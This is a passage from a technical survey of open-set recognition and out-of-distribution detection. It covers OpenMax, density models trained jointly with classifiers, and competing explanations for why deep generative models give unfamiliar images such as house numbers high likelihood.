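Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimising $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. Their method adds a second, parallel plane and accepts only inputs that lie between the two. This removes much of the open space, but what remains is unbounded because the slab extends infinitely along the planes.

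The definition does not say how to measure distance, or in which space.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) measures distance between patterns of class scores, taken from the network just before the softmax. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for great white sharks and whales, but not for baseballs, so an image that raises only the hammerhead score is suspicious.

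Their method, OpenMax, needs no retraining. For each class it does the following:

1. It averages the score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. It measures how far each of those images lies from the mean and keeps the largest distances, 20 in the main experiments.
3. It fits a Weibull distribution to them. This is a standard model for extreme values, and it describes how far out a genuine member of the class can plausibly lie.

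The fit turns a distance $d$ into a probability that the image is an outlier for class $k$:

$$F_k(d) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{d-\tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}\right)$$

with $F_k(d)=0$ for distances below $\tau_k$. For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and reduces the top $\alpha$ of them. The class in rank $i$ has its score $v_i$ multiplied by

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)$$

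(The printed algorithm has only the exponential term in place of $F$, but the accompanying text describes the cumulative probability used here.) The total amount subtracted from the known classes' scores, $\hat v_0 = \sum_i v_i(1-\omega_i)$, becomes the score of a new class, "unknown". A softmax over all the new scores gives the final probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

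Suppose a network with three classes, deer, dog and truck, is shown a kangaroo and gives them scores of 8, 5 and 1. The mean score vector is (10, 3, 0) for deer and (4, 8, 1) for dog, so the kangaroo's score vector is at distance 3 from the deer mean and 5 from the dog mean. Let $\tau=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\kappa=2$ for each class, and let $\alpha=3$.

| Class | Score | Outlier probability | Weight | New score | Softmax | OpenMax |
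|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 8 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 2.76 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Truck | 1 | not used | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Unknown | none | none | none | 6.90 | none | 0.96 |

An ordinary deer with scores (10, 3.5, 0) lies 0.5 from the deer mean, so it keeps its full score and a probability above 0.999. But a kangaroo with scores (9.5, 3, 0.5) would also pass, because it is only 0.7 from the mean.

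Bendale and Boult proved that thresholding the "unknown" probability limits open-space risk. The guarantee holds in the space of class scores, so a strange picture can still produce ordinary scores. Good detection also doesn't require a bound. In a supplement to the preprint, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), they noted that using only the angle between vectors would not restrict open space, since a point can have the right angle and still be far away. Mahalanobis++ also discards length, so its accepted region is an unbounded cone, yet it beat the version that keeps length on most large networks.

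### What OpenMax catches

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network with 57.1% accuracy. They mixed 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with 15,000 from classes the network had not learned and 15,000 "fooling" images. A fooling image is optimised until a network assigns it to a class with near certainty, although people typically see no object in it.

OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for the two-plane method applied to the same scores. OpenMax correctly handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images than a softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the bare network.

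OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting fooling images. It reduced the probability of "baseball" for one such image from 1.00 under softmax to 0.00. The process that generates these images raises one class's score without changing those of related classes, which distorts the usual pattern of scores. Results were less clear for real photographs of unknown classes. For a picture of rocks that the network took for a baseball, the baseball probability rose from 0.15 under softmax to 0.17 under OpenMax. Bendale and Boult kept the threshold on the highest probability to reject images like this, whose scores are low overall.

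They also showed one adversarial example, an image of a hammerhead altered to pass as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected the image, but after slight blurring accepted it as a hammerhead with probability 0.79. They ran no systematic test, arguing that the result would depend on which pairs of classes they picked. OpenMax would accept a hammerhead altered to look like a great white shark, because the two classes have similar patterns. According to the supplement, it would also accept unknown classes that are fine variants of known ones.

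Fitting the Weibull to more than 20 distances caught more unknown and fooling images but rejected too many ordinary ones. Bendale and Boult recommended choosing such settings through a search that uses a sample of unknown images, which again raises the problem of tuning on the inputs one hopes to catch.

On small benchmarks, OpenMax hardly improves on softmax. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown, its AUROC was 69.5%, compared with 67.7% for softmax. Boult, who co-developed OpenMax, and his colleagues later concluded in *Learning and the Unknown* that existing techniques were insufficient for unknown inputs, especially with deep networks.

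### Learning the density together with the classifier

OpenMax and the Mahalanobis score use the features of an already trained network, even where the features of different classes overlap. In 2020, two groups therefore trained the density model and the classifier together.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition*, built on the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short latent vector $z$ (here 32 numbers) and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training normally pulls the latent vectors of all images towards one Gaussian, which leaves the classes mixed together. Sun and colleagues instead gave each class $k$ its own Gaussian, with a learned mean $\mu_k$ and variance 1 in every direction. The training loss adds the reconstruction error, the mismatch between each image's latent distribution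 and its class's Gaussian, and the classification error. Extra connections between encoder and decoder, called a ladder, preserve detail that the deeper layers would otherwise lose.

After training, they fit a Gaussian $f_k$ to the latent vectors of each class. For a new image they take the box that is centred on the class mean and has $z$ at one corner, and compute

$$P_k(z) = 1 - \int_{\text{box}} f_k(t)\,dt$$

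The system rejects the image if $P_k$ is below 0.5 for every class, or if the reconstruction error exceeds a limit that 95% of training images stay within.

This rule is much looser than 0.5 suggests. The probability inside the box is a product of 32 factors, one per direction. For the product to exceed 0.5, an image has to deviate by about 2.3 standard deviations in all 32 directions. If it matches the class mean exactly in a single direction, the box has no volume and $P_k$ is 1, however extreme the other 31 values are. A threshold on the squared Mahalanobis distance would easily reject an image with such extreme values.

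Even so, the method did better than OpenMax on all five small benchmarks that Sun and colleagues used. Its average F1 was 0.837 on MNIST, against 0.798 for OpenMax, and 0.655 on CIFAR-10, against 0.623, although another method did best on CIFAR-10 with 0.700. Adding the density model barely changed accuracy on the known classes, which was 91.2% on CIFAR-10 with and without it. To see which parts mattered, they trained on 15 classes of CIFAR-100 and added up to 85 unknown ones. The class Gaussians visibly improved detection only with the ladder, and adding the reconstruction error then improved it slightly more.

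*Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li et al., 2020) introduced OpenHybrid, which uses a more flexible density. An encoder turns the image into 512 features, which go to both a classifier and a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can compute a likelihood. The classifier and the flow train the encoder together, with equal weight on the classification loss and the negative log-likelihood. The flow ignores the labels and models all known classes at once. At test time, the system passes an image to the classifier only if its likelihood is higher than the lowest likelihood in the training set plus a margin.

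Joint training raised the F-measure on CIFAR-10 to 0.865, from 0.791 when Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder on classification first and then froze it. The model also avoided the likelihood paradox in its best-known case, with an AUROC of 99.8% when CIFAR-10 was the known data and house numbers were the unknown. When the unknown data came from CIFAR-100, which is more similar to CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 95.1%.

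Zhang and colleagues could not prove why this works. The flow measures the density of features that the encoder can change, so in theory the encoder could raise the likelihood of every input by squeezing all the features together, which would make the score useless. Only the classification loss keeps the known classes apart, and it does not constrain the unknown ones.

### How much a better classifier explains

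Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, questioned whether such designs were needed. They trained three open-set methods on the standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. The new methods often came with better training schedules, so some of their advantage might come from better classification.

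To test this, they took the plain softmax baseline and trained it longer, with stronger data augmentation and with label smoothing, which softens the target probabilities. They then replaced the softmax confidence with the largest class score before the softmax, the maximum logit. The softmax cancels much of the information about the length of the feature vector, and unknown images tend to have shorter ones. These are AUROCs in percent. The first three rows are earlier published figures, and CIFAR+50 means four CIFAR-10 classes known and 50 CIFAR-100 classes unknown:

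| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, earlier training | 88.6 | 67.7 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| OpenMax | 89.4 | 69.5 | 79.6 | 57.6 |
| OpenHybrid | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 79.3 |
| Softmax, better training | 96.0 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 97.1 | 93.6 | 96.5 | 83.0 |

Better training alone accounts for 22.4 of the 25.9 points gained on CIFAR-10. OpenHybrid still leads on that dataset, but when Vaze and colleagues trained it in their setting, it scored well below its published results. They suspected that the training budget caused the gap, since the original had run for 10,000 epochs. When they gave the best competing method the same improved training, it matched the maximum logit on average.

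Their explanation is that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. This is incomplete, because calibration concerns only images of the known classes. A network can be perfectly calibrated on deer and dogs and still classify every kangaroo as a deer with full confidence.

The correlation was weaker on ImageNet across networks of many designs, at 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was almost perfect. In the same experiments, the similarity of the unknown classes to the known ones affected AUROC far more than the number of unknown classes. Going from 1,000 random unknown classes to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points, while choosing similar classes instead of dissimilar ones lowered it by 5 to 6.

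More recent work finds that higher accuracy does not always bring better detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection scores on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network, and then fell slightly. They attribute the fall to aggressive training recipes, such as blending pairs of images, which compress the features and make familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. A ResNet's detection may therefore improve when its accuracy gains come from greater size but not when they come from the training recipe. Li and colleagues likewise found a nearly linear relation between accuracy and detection among weaker ImageNet models, but much more scatter from about 75% accuracy upwards, where pretraining data made a larger difference.

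The maximum logit has held up better than the general rule. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that scores sensitive to feature length, such as the maximum logit, did consistently well in large-scale tests. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network on collected examples of unknown inputs, had been the best method on standard benchmarks but did poorly in the large-scale tests.

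Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, explain why. Methods of this kind train the network to give the collected unknowns short feature vectors. If those unknowns resemble some known classes, the features of the known classes shrink too, and no later score can restore the lost information. The problem doesn't show up on small benchmarks because their collected unknowns look nothing like the known classes. Giving the unknowns a separate output prevents the shrinking, and in their experiments this simple design worked best with a score that uses feature length.

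Training a classifier on collected examples of unknown classes does not guarantee that it will reject other unknown classes. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, combined three training methods with five scores, including OpenMax. Most combinations worked well on the unknown classes used in training and poorly on new ones. OpenMax did benefit from better-trained networks, which fits the view that the features matter more than the score. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, report a stronger result, that the gap between the two kinds of detector they compared disappeared as pretrained networks grew.

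Better features do not fully solve the problem of unknown classes that resemble known ones. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tests a classifier built on DINOv2 on bird species. The classifier wrongly accepted 16.3% of all unknown birds, and 44.2% of those to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. Some of that difference is built in, because the system uses the same confidence to decide which birds to accept. But stronger features had raised accuracy on the known species without removing these confident mistakes.

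## Why deep generative models give unfamiliar images high likelihood

The Mahalanobis score, OpenMax and OpenHybrid all measure features that a network learned for classification, so they can miss anything the network didn't need to represent to classify its training data. A deep generative model avoids this dependence by estimating a density over raw pixels, without labels. But Nalisnick and colleagues found that such models often give unfamiliar images higher likelihood than the training data. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for this likelihood paradox, some of which contradict each other.

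### How a generative model computes a likelihood

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, treats a picture as a long sequence of pixel values and predicts each value from the ones before it. The likelihood is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In a variational autoencoder, a decoder turns a latent vector $z$ into a distribution over images. The likelihood of an image is its average probability over all latent vectors. No one can compute that average exactly for a large network, so researchers use a lower bound or an estimate.

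A normalizing flow, the kind of model that OpenHybrid fits to features, gives an exact value. Its invertible network $f$ maps a picture $x$ to a latent vector $z = f(x)$ of the same length, and training makes the latent vectors of the training pictures look like draws from a standard Gaussian $p_Z$. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the picture:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

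The second term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Suppose $x$ is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The flow multiplies $x$ by 10 to get $z$, which follows a standard Gaussian. This spreads the same probability over ten times the length, so the density at $x$ is ten times the Gaussian density at $z$.

All three kinds of model learn by raising the likelihood of the training pictures. Total probability is 1, so raising the density in one place lowers it somewhere else. People therefore expected unfamiliar pictures to get low likelihood.

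Papers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2$(likelihood) divided by the number of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 brightness levels would need 8 bits per dimension.

### House numbers score higher than photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a widely used flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured the average cost of several kinds of picture:

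| Pictures | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Uniform grey | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

Images of house numbers need 1.075 fewer bits per value than CIFAR-10 test photographs. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, or a density ratio of $2^{3300}$. The whole distribution of house-number scores lay further towards high likelihood, so a few odd pictures did not cause the gap. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC of 2.6% for the same pair of datasets with another flow, ResFlow. This means that if one image is drawn at random from each dataset, the house number gets the higher likelihood about 97% of the time.

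The failure occurs in only one direction, when a model trained on the more varied of two datasets gives higher likelihood to images from the simpler one. In the other direction, when Kim and Yoon trained ResFlow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 99.7%. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same asymmetry with Glow, both on this pair and between Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and the handwritten digits of MNIST. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way on both pairs.

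Neither an unlucky training run nor training for too long explains the gap in likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different starting points, the gap hardly changed. The house-number images also had the higher likelihood throughout training.

The volume term alone does not explain why house numbers get a higher likelihood than photographs. In the ordinary Glow model, house numbers scored much higher on the volume term and slightly lower on the Gaussian term, as one would hope. But when Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow that stretches space by the same factor for every picture, house numbers still got the higher likelihood. Only the Gaussian term can differ between pictures in that version, so the house numbers must have landed closer to the centre of the Gaussian.

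### Low variance and low entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result for the constant-volume model by the spread of the pixel values. They approximated $\log p$ around an average picture $x_0$ by its value, slope and curvature. If the unfamiliar distribution $q$ and the training distribution $p^*$ have the same mean, the slope terms cancel and the difference in average log-likelihood is

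$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so a dataset that stays close to the mean loses less. For the constant-volume Glow, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,a_1^2 + 6.5\,a_2^2 + 14.5\,a_3^2\right)$$

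Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian, and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ depend on the network's weights for the three colour channels. The other numbers are how much larger the variance of CIFAR-10, summed over all pixel positions, is than that of SVHN. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts that SVHN gets a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

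One direct test supports the account. Pulling an image's pixel values towards middle grey reduces their variance, and doing so raised the likelihood of both photographs and house numbers. The account also gives the right order for a model trained on ImageNet, whose images have the highest variance. The model assigned slightly higher likelihood to both CIFAR sets than to ImageNet, and much higher likelihood to house numbers.

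Still, the approximation is crude. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that it amounts to treating the whole model as a single Gaussian. The final formula also uses only the variance of each individual pixel. Shuffling the pixels of a house-number image would leave the total variance unchanged, but the result would look like static, and a flow would almost certainly give it a much lower likelihood.

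Entropy captures more of what makes a dataset simple. The entropy $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$ measures how spread out a distribution is, taking into account how its pixels depend on each other. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q, p)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$. It is never negative, and it grows as the model $p$ describes $q$ less well. This mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood the model gives to unfamiliar data, but that average can still be higher than the average for familiar data if the unfamiliar data has low enough entropy.

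The figures for Glow allow a rough estimate of both terms. A Glow model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per value for new house numbers, and one trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 images. If these figures approximate the entropy of each dataset, house numbers have an advantage of 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.407 bits from lower entropy. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.389 bits for house numbers, so the mismatch penalty is 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.332 bits, which leaves the observed net advantage of 1.075. Neither model is perfect, so both entropies are overestimates. Even so, the penalty is remarkably small for a model trained without any house numbers.

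Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often an individual house number gets a higher likelihood than a photograph, which the averages alone do not establish. If the log-likelihood of a random house number minus that of a random photograph has mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the house number has the higher likelihood with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. When $\mu = 5\sigma$, this probability is at least 96%.

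Kim and Yoon tested the entropy account by adding Gaussian noise to images of house numbers, which raises their entropy but leaves the digits readable. They used Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The AUROC was close to 0% with almost no noise and close to 100% once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01. The content of the images had not changed, so something else clearly caused the change in likelihood. However, the noise may also increase the mismatch term, so the experiment does not isolate entropy as the cause.

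A more basic limit of this explanation is that the identity is algebraic and holds for any model and any data. It shows how large the mismatch penalty would have to be for detection to work, but not why the penalty is so small in practice.

### High density with almost no probability

A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high likelihood to images of house numbers but never generates one. This happens because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter more than the density.

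A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how far the two can come apart. The log-density at a point $z$ is a constant minus $\frac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$, so it is highest at the centre. Each coordinate has an average square of 1, so a typical sample has $\lVert z \rVert^2 \approx 3{,}072$, and the centre is denser by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3{,}072 = 1{,}536 \text{ nats}$$

or about 2,200 bits. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) Yet almost no samples fall near the centre. Their distance from it averages 55.4 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so even a sample at a distance of 50 would be more than seven standard deviations out. A ball with half the radius of that shell has $2^{-3072}$ of the volume, and no density advantage of 1,536 nats can make up for that.

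In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the typical set. A distribution's typical set contains the points whose log-density is close to the average, and in high dimensions it holds nearly all the probability. Images of house numbers might lie outside the typical set, in a region of higher density. If so, a detector should reject inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with low likelihood. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues likewise argue that a model's typical set and its region of highest density need not coincide, so assigning high likelihood to unfamiliar images does not prove that the model is badly calibrated.

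A geometric version of the argument also accounts for the asymmetry between simple and complex data. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, consider a model in three dimensions that consists of two distant Gaussians. The main one, for familiar data, spreads widely in two directions and is very thin in the third. The other has a tiny weight $\delta$, spreads widely in one direction and is very thin in two. Let the wide standard deviation be $\sigma$ and the thin one $\varepsilon$. The peak of the small Gaussian is the higher of the two whenever, approximately,

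$$\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the small Gaussian's peak is ten times as high, but only one sample in a million comes from it. It is thin in an additional direction, so it takes up very little volume, and a small amount of probability gives it a high density.

House numbers would correspond to the small Gaussian if they vary in fewer independent ways than CIFAR-10 photographs. When the unfamiliar data is more complex than the training data, it fills more volume, so a high density there would mean a large total probability, and the model would generate such pictures. Kamkari and colleagues also found the paradox in diffusion models, a newer kind of model that generates pictures by removing noise step by step.

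### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Volume explains how a model can give house numbers a high density without generating them, but not why the density ends up on house numbers in particular. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the reason in the building blocks of flows such as Glow, called coupling layers. Each layer divides its input into a visible part $x_v$ and a hidden part $x_h$. It leaves the visible part alone and changes the hidden part:

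$$y_h = \left(x_h + t(x_v)\right) \odot \exp\left(s(x_v)\right)$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from the visible part alone, and $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The layer adds the sum of the values of $s$ to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies $x_h + t(x_v)$, which moves the latent vector away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the likelihood. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood overall only when $-t(x_v)$ closely predicts the hidden pixels.

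In a common design, hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the colour of the surrounding pixels is usually a good prediction for a hidden one. This works for nearly any natural picture, and best for smooth ones. If the prediction error halves, the scale can double, which adds one bit of log-likelihood per hidden value. The advantage of 1.075 bits therefore corresponds roughly to prediction errors half as large for house numbers as for photographs.

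Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by displaying the outputs of individual layers. In a flow trained only on images of clothing, the layers accurately predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits, and the scales were largest in areas of a single colour. They then hid the top or bottom half of the image, so that neighbouring pixels were of little use. The first layer predicted badly, but the later ones reconstructed the hidden half of a digit almost perfectly. The first layer had evidently stored information about one half of the image in the other, where the next layer could use it.

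To test whether these shortcuts cause the paradox, they made the shortcuts harder to use by narrowing the network inside each coupling layer so that it could pass on only a few numbers. The flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. For a flow trained on faces, the gap shrank, but house numbers still got a slightly higher likelihood than faces. The shortcuts are therefore a cause, though perhaps not the only one.

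A flow can also separate the datasets, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed by training one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of house-number images. But ordinary training does not favor that solution. They proved that for any model with bounded density, there is another that assigns the same density as the first to every training image and an arbitrarily high density to any finite set of other images. Both models score equally on the training objective, so which one is learned depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

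The shape of the latent distribution may add to the problem. Kamoi and Kobayashi note that a flow has to map one connected Gaussian onto data that may form separate clusters, which tends to leave regions of high density between the clusters. They trained a small flow on two clusters of points in a plane. Points in the empty region between them got an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of the data. With two Gaussians in the latent space instead of one, the average for the empty region fell to −40.11. However, a model with a single Gaussian trained on images of just one kind of clothing, which should not form widely separated clusters, still gave digits high likelihood.

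Coupling layers exist only in flows, so other models must give unfamiliar images high likelihood for a different reason. Autoregressive models predict pixels explicitly, so they could exploit smooth areas just as well. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) compares five models, including Glow, an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, and finds that they rank CIFAR-10 test pictures in a similar order, with smooth, clean pictures first and busy, textured ones last. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searches for the pictures to which diffusion models give the highest density and finds blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. It also finds that a picture's density rises as its compressed file size falls.

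If local pixel patterns cause the problem, a density model should do better on features that describe what a picture shows. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a flow to features from a classifier trained on ImageNet. With faces or house numbers as the known data, the AUROC was close to 100%. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, it was 73%, far better than on pixels but well below OpenHybrid's result on the same pair. The features had 1,792 dimensions, so the improvement did not come from drastically reducing the number of dimensions.

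Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that the problem is working in pixel space rather than likelihood itself. When they applied a diffusion model to the features of pretrained encoders, its likelihood detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best other methods.

### A perfect density in different coordinates

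The objection of Le Lan and Dinh, that density depends on the choice of coordinates, applies even to a perfect model. Take a distribution whose density is positive everywhere on a convex region, and replace each coordinate by its cumulative probability given the earlier ones:

$$u_i = P(X_i \le x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

An invertible change of coordinates can make the data uniformly distributed over a cube, with a density of 1 at every point. A density threshold then accepts all inputs or rejects all of them, and a typicality test accepts all of them.

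Other changes of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. Le Lan and Dinh proved that, for any continuous score with a positive lower bound, there are coordinates in which each point's density equals its score. Requiring a particular overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not prevent changes in ranking, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving that distribution unchanged.

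Density can fail to identify outliers even without contrived coordinates. Suppose about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are close to black. The white pixels stand out to a viewer. But if the dark shades fill a region of colour space a thousand times larger than the white shades do, the two groups have the same density, and no density threshold can separate them.

These results show that even a perfect density does not guarantee reliable detection. They do not show that the choice of coordinates causes the failure on house numbers, since pixel values are a natural choice and were not picked to mislead a detector. They support Smyth's point that setting a density threshold means guessing where unknown inputs fall. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the optimal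 score if unknown inputs are spread uniformly. In pixel space, uniformly distributed pictures look like static, and the Glow model gives static a very low likelihood, at 15.773 bits per value. House numbers, however, are about as far from uniform as natural pictures get.

A ratio of two densities does not have this weakness, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Several scores designed to fix the failure use such a ratio, but they require guessing what the second density should be.

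### Whether the model is wrong

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the models. They consider it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number. Its density at such images is then zero, and a model that assigns them high density is wrong. Changing coordinates doesn't affect this argument, because a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates.

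A model can rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones with only a tiny error in average log-likelihood or in the samples it generates. Suppose there are a million possible photographs, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible images of house numbers, which have a true probability of zero. A model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the house numbers and 99% to the photographs, spread evenly within each group. Each photograph then has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each house number one in a million, so every house number is more likely than every photograph. But the average log-likelihood of the photographs has dropped only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, and 99% of the model's samples are still photographs. With only 100 possible house numbers, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough to rank them all above the photographs.

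Zhang and colleagues also object to the typical-set account. If a vector has 100 independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 75%, the most likely vector is all ones, but it lies outside the typical set, which consists of vectors with about 75 ones. Replacing any one of those vectors with the all-ones vector would give a set that is just as small and slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot be the reason for calling the all-ones vector anomalous.

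This is correct, but it matters less in practice than it seems. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ vectors with exactly 75 ones, and a detector that rejects the all-ones vector raises almost no additional false alarms. Whether rejecting it is useful depends on which anomalies one expects. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that no score computed from a single input can beat chance against every possible unfamiliar distribution, even if it uses the true density. For example, the density of a two-dimensional Gaussian depends only on the distance from the centre. Sliding every point around its circle onto a diagonal line produces an obviously different distribution with exactly the same likelihoods.

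Several of the explanations fit together. The variance argument is a special case of the entropy argument, because a Gaussian with smaller variances has lower entropy. The entropy identity does not determine the size of the mismatch penalty, but Kirichenko and colleagues explain why it is small. A model that predicts pixels from their neighbours describes house numbers nearly as well as photographs. Kamkari and colleagues explain how the resulting density can be so high without affecting what the model generates. They present this as a complement to Kirichenko and colleagues' account.

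The main disagreement is about the true distribution of the data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could assign higher likelihood to house numbers, and the typical-set account, as many have understood it, depends on the same claim. Zhang and colleagues reject this claim, although they acknowledge that the original typicality paper referred to the typical set of the model. If house numbers lie outside the typical set of a faulty model, Zhang and colleagues and the typicality paper can both be right. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also concede that poor fit may be part of the problem. If the true distributions do not overlap, a perfect model would give house numbers a log-likelihood of negative infinity, which no one has observed.

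Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption that the distributions do not overlap. Adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the photographs makes their density positive everywhere, including at house numbers. If the noise is slight, however, the true density at a picture unlike any of the photographs would be extremely small, so in pixel coordinates a perfect model would still rank house numbers far below the photographs.

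*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* provides the strongest evidence that the models are wrong. It reports training Glow and an autoregressive model on a single picture, the one to which the original models had given the lowest density. Both still gave many other, simple pictures higher density than the training picture. Entropy cannot explain this, because a dataset of one picture has the lowest possible entropy. By the identity, other pictures can then have higher density only if the model fits its training picture badly. The high density of simple pictures must therefore come at least partly from the networks and how they learn.

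Better generative models will not necessarily correct this error, because it barely lowers the likelihood and hardly shows in the samples. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which a worse model detects better. They treated one trained Glow model as the true distribution and partly trained a second one on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fit new samples less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it separated them from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the true density. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also reports that partly trained flows match fully trained ones at detection and usually outperform them.

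## Corrections to the likelihood score

A model trained on photographs almost never generates house numbers, so it must contain some information that separates the two. Several groups have therefore kept the model and changed the score. Each correction is based on a guess about what inflates the likelihood and tends to fail where that guess is wrong.

### Rejecting likelihoods that are too high

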